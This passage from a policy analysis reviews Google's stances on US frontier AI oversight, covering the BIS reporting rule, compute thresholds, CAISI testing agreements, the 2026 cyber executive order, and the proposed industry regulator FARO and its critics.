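Chaudhry's other proposals would have helped the government check what companies told it. Employees could confidentially report concerns if they thought their company's account was misleading, and a national registry would track large collections of advanced chips. These measures would have addressed a weakness in the BIS plan, which depended almost entirely on companies describing themselves accurately. But raw data on how to get dangerous help from a model would be far more harmful in the wrong hands than a summary, so his plan would have made the associations' security worries more serious. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, simply called the overall proposal valuable for giving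 the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and clusters.

### Google's argument about disclosure

In its March 2025 filing on Trump's AI Action Plan, Google urged the government to oppose disclosure requirements that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. It preferred model cards (short public documents on what a model can do and where it fails) and technical reports, which companies already published.

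The passage is in a part of the filing about international policy, and the only jurisdiction it names is the European Union, so it was not a comment on the BIS proposal. Its argument is also much stronger against public disclosure than against confidential reports to a government agency, because competitors would not have seen what Google sent to BIS unless it leaked. Model cards would have been a poor substitute for those reports, because they are for customers and users and appear once a model is ready, whereas BIS wanted to know about training plans and the security of unreleased weights.

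By June 2026 Google was willing to accept some compulsory disclosure if it was confidential. It proposed that independent auditors check each year whether a lab had followed its own published safety framework, and send confidential final reports to FARO, the industry-funded regulator Google had proposed. Auditors would work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", partly to protect intellectual property. Chaudhry had asked for almost the opposite. An auditor limited to an agreed set of documents is unlikely to find an alarming test result that the company left out.

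### Google's argument about counting operations

Google had doubts about numerical thresholds before it proposed FARO. In 2025 it wrote that technical standards were often better than thresholds in law because standards could keep up with the technology. In June 2026 it said that the number of operations used in training was "over- and under-broad" as a measure of risk. A threshold based on that number can cover a very large model that poses little danger and miss a smaller one that could help with a cyberattack.

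Google suggested, however, that 10^26 operations could serve as an initial criterion for a frontier model while NIST or FARO "promptly" developed a standard based on capabilities. The new standard would measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Chaudhry wrote in 2024 that better algorithms were making models more capable while reducing the computing power they needed. If that continues, a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models, which supports half of Google's criticism. But the trend is not evidence for the other half, that the threshold also catches harmless models, and Google gave no examples of these.

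Because of the same trend, Google's own interim plan, a rule that started at 10^26 operations, could miss dangerous models until the capability standard was ready. This matters less for membership of FARO, because a company would join once it had developed a single frontier model. But Google also wanted labs to confirm that they had followed their safety frameworks before releasing each materially new frontier model, and the threshold could miss some of those models.

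Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would help. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly. But BIS wrote that updates might limit how many more companies had to report, which suggests that it was thinking of raising the threshold.

A capability standard has a different limitation, which Google's paper does not address. It can't be applied until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it begins. Google's proposed standard could therefore replace the computing threshold for deciding which finished models need extra safeguards, but not for requiring advance notice of training, which was a large part of what BIS wanted from companies.

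## Government testing of Google's models

Since February 2024 Google has belonged to a consortium that helps the US government work out how to test AI. Members decide for themselves what to share. The government did not announce an agreement to test Google's own models until May 2026. Google chose to sign that agreement and could have refused, because no federal law requires it to submit a model for testing.

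### The consortium and the first agreements

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 8 February 2024. It had more than 200 members, and NIST described it as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet assembled. Its members were to help the new institute with work from Biden's order, including guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management and watermarking AI-generated content. A company could take part without handing over a model by contributing expertise or data instead.

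Google told CIO Dive that it looked forward to participating and sharing its expertise. Walker added that the members could work together to "align responsible AI practices globally" and make sure the technology benefited everyone. Google did not offer the government access to a model in either statement.

The first membership list that NIST published includes Google and its main competitors, but also the New York Public Library and the tractor maker Deere & Company. Google is still among the roughly 190 entries on the current "NIST AI Consortium" list, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026. Neither the lists nor the launch notice records what any member contributed, so Google's membership does not show that it shared a model or did much work.

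The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk does not explain why Google was not included. Google had not necessarily refused, and it may have given officials informal access to some models before 2026.

### "Home government" testing

Google set out how it thought government testing should work in its March 2025 filing on Trump's AI Action Plan. Google proposed an arrangement that would work roughly like this:

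1. The administration identifies which abilities of the most advanced models could threaten national security, and develops protocols and safeguards with industry.
2. The Commerce Department and NIST lead on creating voluntary evaluations for the major risks, safety benchmarks and security guidelines. They also help private companies that evaluate AI to get started.
3. The United States works with allied countries to agree on standards and on thresholds for risk.
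4. A developer whose model has dangerous abilities works with its "home government" on narrow, rigorous tests of them.
5. Other countries accept the results and let the model onto their markets without further government evaluations. Google called this "test once, run everywhere".

Google's main argument for involving the government was that the government has unique expertise in national security, cyber threats, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is convincing, because a tester has to know a good deal about a weapon to judge whether a model's instructions for making it would work, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A company could hire excellent biologists and still be unable to check a model's answers against classified research.

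Google argued for a single test mostly on trade grounds, warning that foreign governments could use duplicate testing before release as a protectionist barrier. It did not make the security argument, which is that each additional government testing an unreleased model adds a place from which someone could steal it.

The evaluations would be voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could skip them for the model that most needed them. Google proposed no penalty for doing so.

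The proposal would also have other countries give up further evaluations of their own, even though the home government would test only for abilities that matter for national security. A test of whether a model helps with nerve agents doesn't show how it behaves in Swahili or whether it gives dangerous medical advice. Google could have asked other countries to accept the security results while leaving them free to test for everything else.

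Other countries might also doubt that the tester was impartial. In the same filing, Google asked Washington to promote exports of American AI and to fight foreign rules that held them back. If Washington did so, it would be helping to sell the same models it certified as safe.

### The agreement of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

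NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main public account of the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and carry out related research. Staff from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be capable of answering it. Testing only the public version would measure how well the refusals work, but could miss what the model can do for an attacker who gets around them or steals the weights.

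NIST did not say in its announcement which Google models the agreement covers, how long before release CAISI receives them, or what happens if a test reveals a problem. It described the resulting product improvements as "voluntary", which suggests that CAISI cannot order Google to fix a problem. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not break the number down by company, so it is unclear whether any involved Google.

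Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Microsoft, Google And xAI Will Let The Government Test Their AI Models*, that Google declined to comment further on the agreement. But Microsoft explained that CAISI offered technical, scientific and national security expertise beyond Microsoft's own.

Gold also quoted Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the big companies. She thought the partnerships could give it more resources. Those resources would make testing more thorough but also make CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests.

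The timing is easier to explain than the terms, because a month earlier Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations over its hacking abilities, and the White House was considering a formal review process for new models. By late June the government was openly pressing the companies that had not joined. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Google, OpenAI and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House had called on Meta to do the same. A company can still refuse such a request, but refusing hurts it politically.

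### Early access under the June 2026 order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the government a second way to see models early, with the intelligence agencies in a leading role. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

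Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. These partners would get the model early so they could use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore precede the partners' access, and the public might have to wait longer.

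The order states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much administrative machinery it creates. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before deployment. That description is hard to reconcile with the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier.

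In its paper that month, Google wrote that frontier labs "should notify and provide early access to" the government when a model advances the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security. This is slightly broader than the order, whose benchmarks cover only cyber abilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would fit Google's description but might not meet the NSA's threshold.

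What this support has meant in practice is hard to tell because the government has kept the framework secret. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and that Google was among the companies that had not seen the details before a White House briefing. On 4 August, the day of the briefing, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only companies that might take part would learn the contents.

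The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). But the public still did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in September. There are good reasons to hide the benchmark questions, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the government must hide how long it has access to a model, or what it does if it finds a serious danger.

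### How FARO would work

The main proposal in Google's June paper was FARO, which would set safety standards and check that labs followed them. It would work alongside the national security agencies' early access to models without replacing it.

Every company that had developed a frontier model would belong to FARO, and the board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Google did not say how many of each there would be. It named the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible federal overseers.

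The closest model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google wrote that such organisations make and enforce binding rules for their members, while a government agency supervises them and holds an "ultimate veto". It argued that a private body could pay market salaries to attract AI experts, some of whom would have security clearances. That is an advantage given what Ji said about CAISI's resources.

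Google wanted to begin with "procedural" audits, yearly checks of whether a lab had followed its own published framework. If a lab had promised in its framework to test for biological weapons risks before every major release, the auditor would check that it had run the test, but not whether the test was any good or whether the model was dangerous. A lab could therefore pass easily if its framework was undemanding.

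"Substantive" audits would begin only after FARO had adopted technical standards. Labs might then have to submit the models themselves to independent auditors. FARO's system would not include outside testing of models before this stage, and Google gave no date for it.

Before an auditor finalised a report, the lab could respond to the findings and present a plan to fix the problems found. The final report would go to FARO in confidence. It is fair to let a lab fix an honest mistake, but FARO might never learn that the lab had broken its own rules unless the final report included the original finding.

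Google was also unclear about how much of this would be compulsory. The paper describes regulators with binding rules and discusses "requirements" for audits, but it also says that labs "could" hire auditors in the meantime. In the post introducing the paper, Walker wrote that the organisation would verify "independent, voluntary audits". If the audits are voluntary, FARO would at first have much less power than the comparison with FINRA suggests.

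Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon proposed something more demanding. In July 2026, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested that labs should share models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release. This would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them. The standards body would examine models from the beginning, whereas FARO would begin with documents. Hassabis's position gives his view weight, but the company's paper did not commit Google to his timetable. He hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

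Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Google's paper tasked FARO with verifying safety practices before launch but did not specify whether FARO could stop a launch if a lab failed verification.

### Gondwe's criticism of FARO

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, published a detailed critique in August, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026). He accepted that regulators need technical expertise and that Google had identified real weaknesses in the current system. But he worried about FARO's independence, because the companies it regulated would help to fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board.

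Google's paper partly addresses this with the independent directors and the federal veto. These protections are useful, but they depend on details Google left open. A board with two independent directors and ten from industry would fit its description. Gondwe wanted a board majority representing the public interest, legally required funding with an independent administrator, and limits on officials moving between FARO and the companies. Google could accept all three without changing the basic design.

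He also objected to Google's wish to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator has to be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete, and he feared that companies would portray any delay as a threat to the country. The paper does not answer this objection well. A board can reasonably consider the drawbacks of delay, but the companies already have a strong incentive to point them out, and FARO's main purpose would be safety.

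Google defended keeping audit findings secret by arguing that publishing them could help attackers and expose intellectual property. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but not to withhold whether a lab passed. Gondwe instead proposed a public summary with narrow exceptions for security risks and trade secrets. Google did want labs to publish their frameworks, so outsiders could read what a lab had promised but not whether the auditor found that it had kept those promises.

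Gondwe's argument about other countries applies to Google's 2025 proposal as well as to FARO. Google hoped that foreign governments would automatically accept models FARO had verified. Gondwe replied that countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia would then depend on standards they had little part in writing, from a regulator that might not care about failures in local languages or weak protections for workers. In Google's paper, reciprocity depends on governments agreeing to it, so a country could decline. But a small country might find it hard to decline if that meant going without the best models.

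FARO would also make reciprocity harder to justify than it was in 2025. Other countries would rely on an industry-funded body, whereas the earlier plan would have had them rely on tests by a government with access to secret intelligence. In its first years, the body would mostly check whether labs had followed their own rules. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* said it was unclear why companies outside the United States would submit to American approval under Hassabis's version. China had called for a global organisation open to all countries, and Britain already had its own testing institute.

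Gondwe's broadest complaint was that Google wanted its proposed regulator to handle only dramatic dangers such as cyberattacks, and left slower harms to existing law. He gave the example of a local newspaper that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, although no chatbot clearly copies an article. The complaint is a little unfair to Google, which also asked for new federal rules on chatbots for children and on watermarking. But neither those rules nor a better test for biological weapons would help the newspaper.

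### A standards body without the government

By September 2026 Google was reportedly working on an AI standards body without the federal overseer that its June paper had called for. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies planned to launch it on their own by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

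The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) explained in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google may therefore still have wanted a federal overseer. But the change removes the veto, which was the strongest reply in Google's paper to the charge that the industry would be regulating itself. Stan also noted that nobody had yet specified the new body's enforcement powers.

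*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of The Information's report, gives more detail on testing. The new body would support tests by outside organisations before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted to supplement its tests, but had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.
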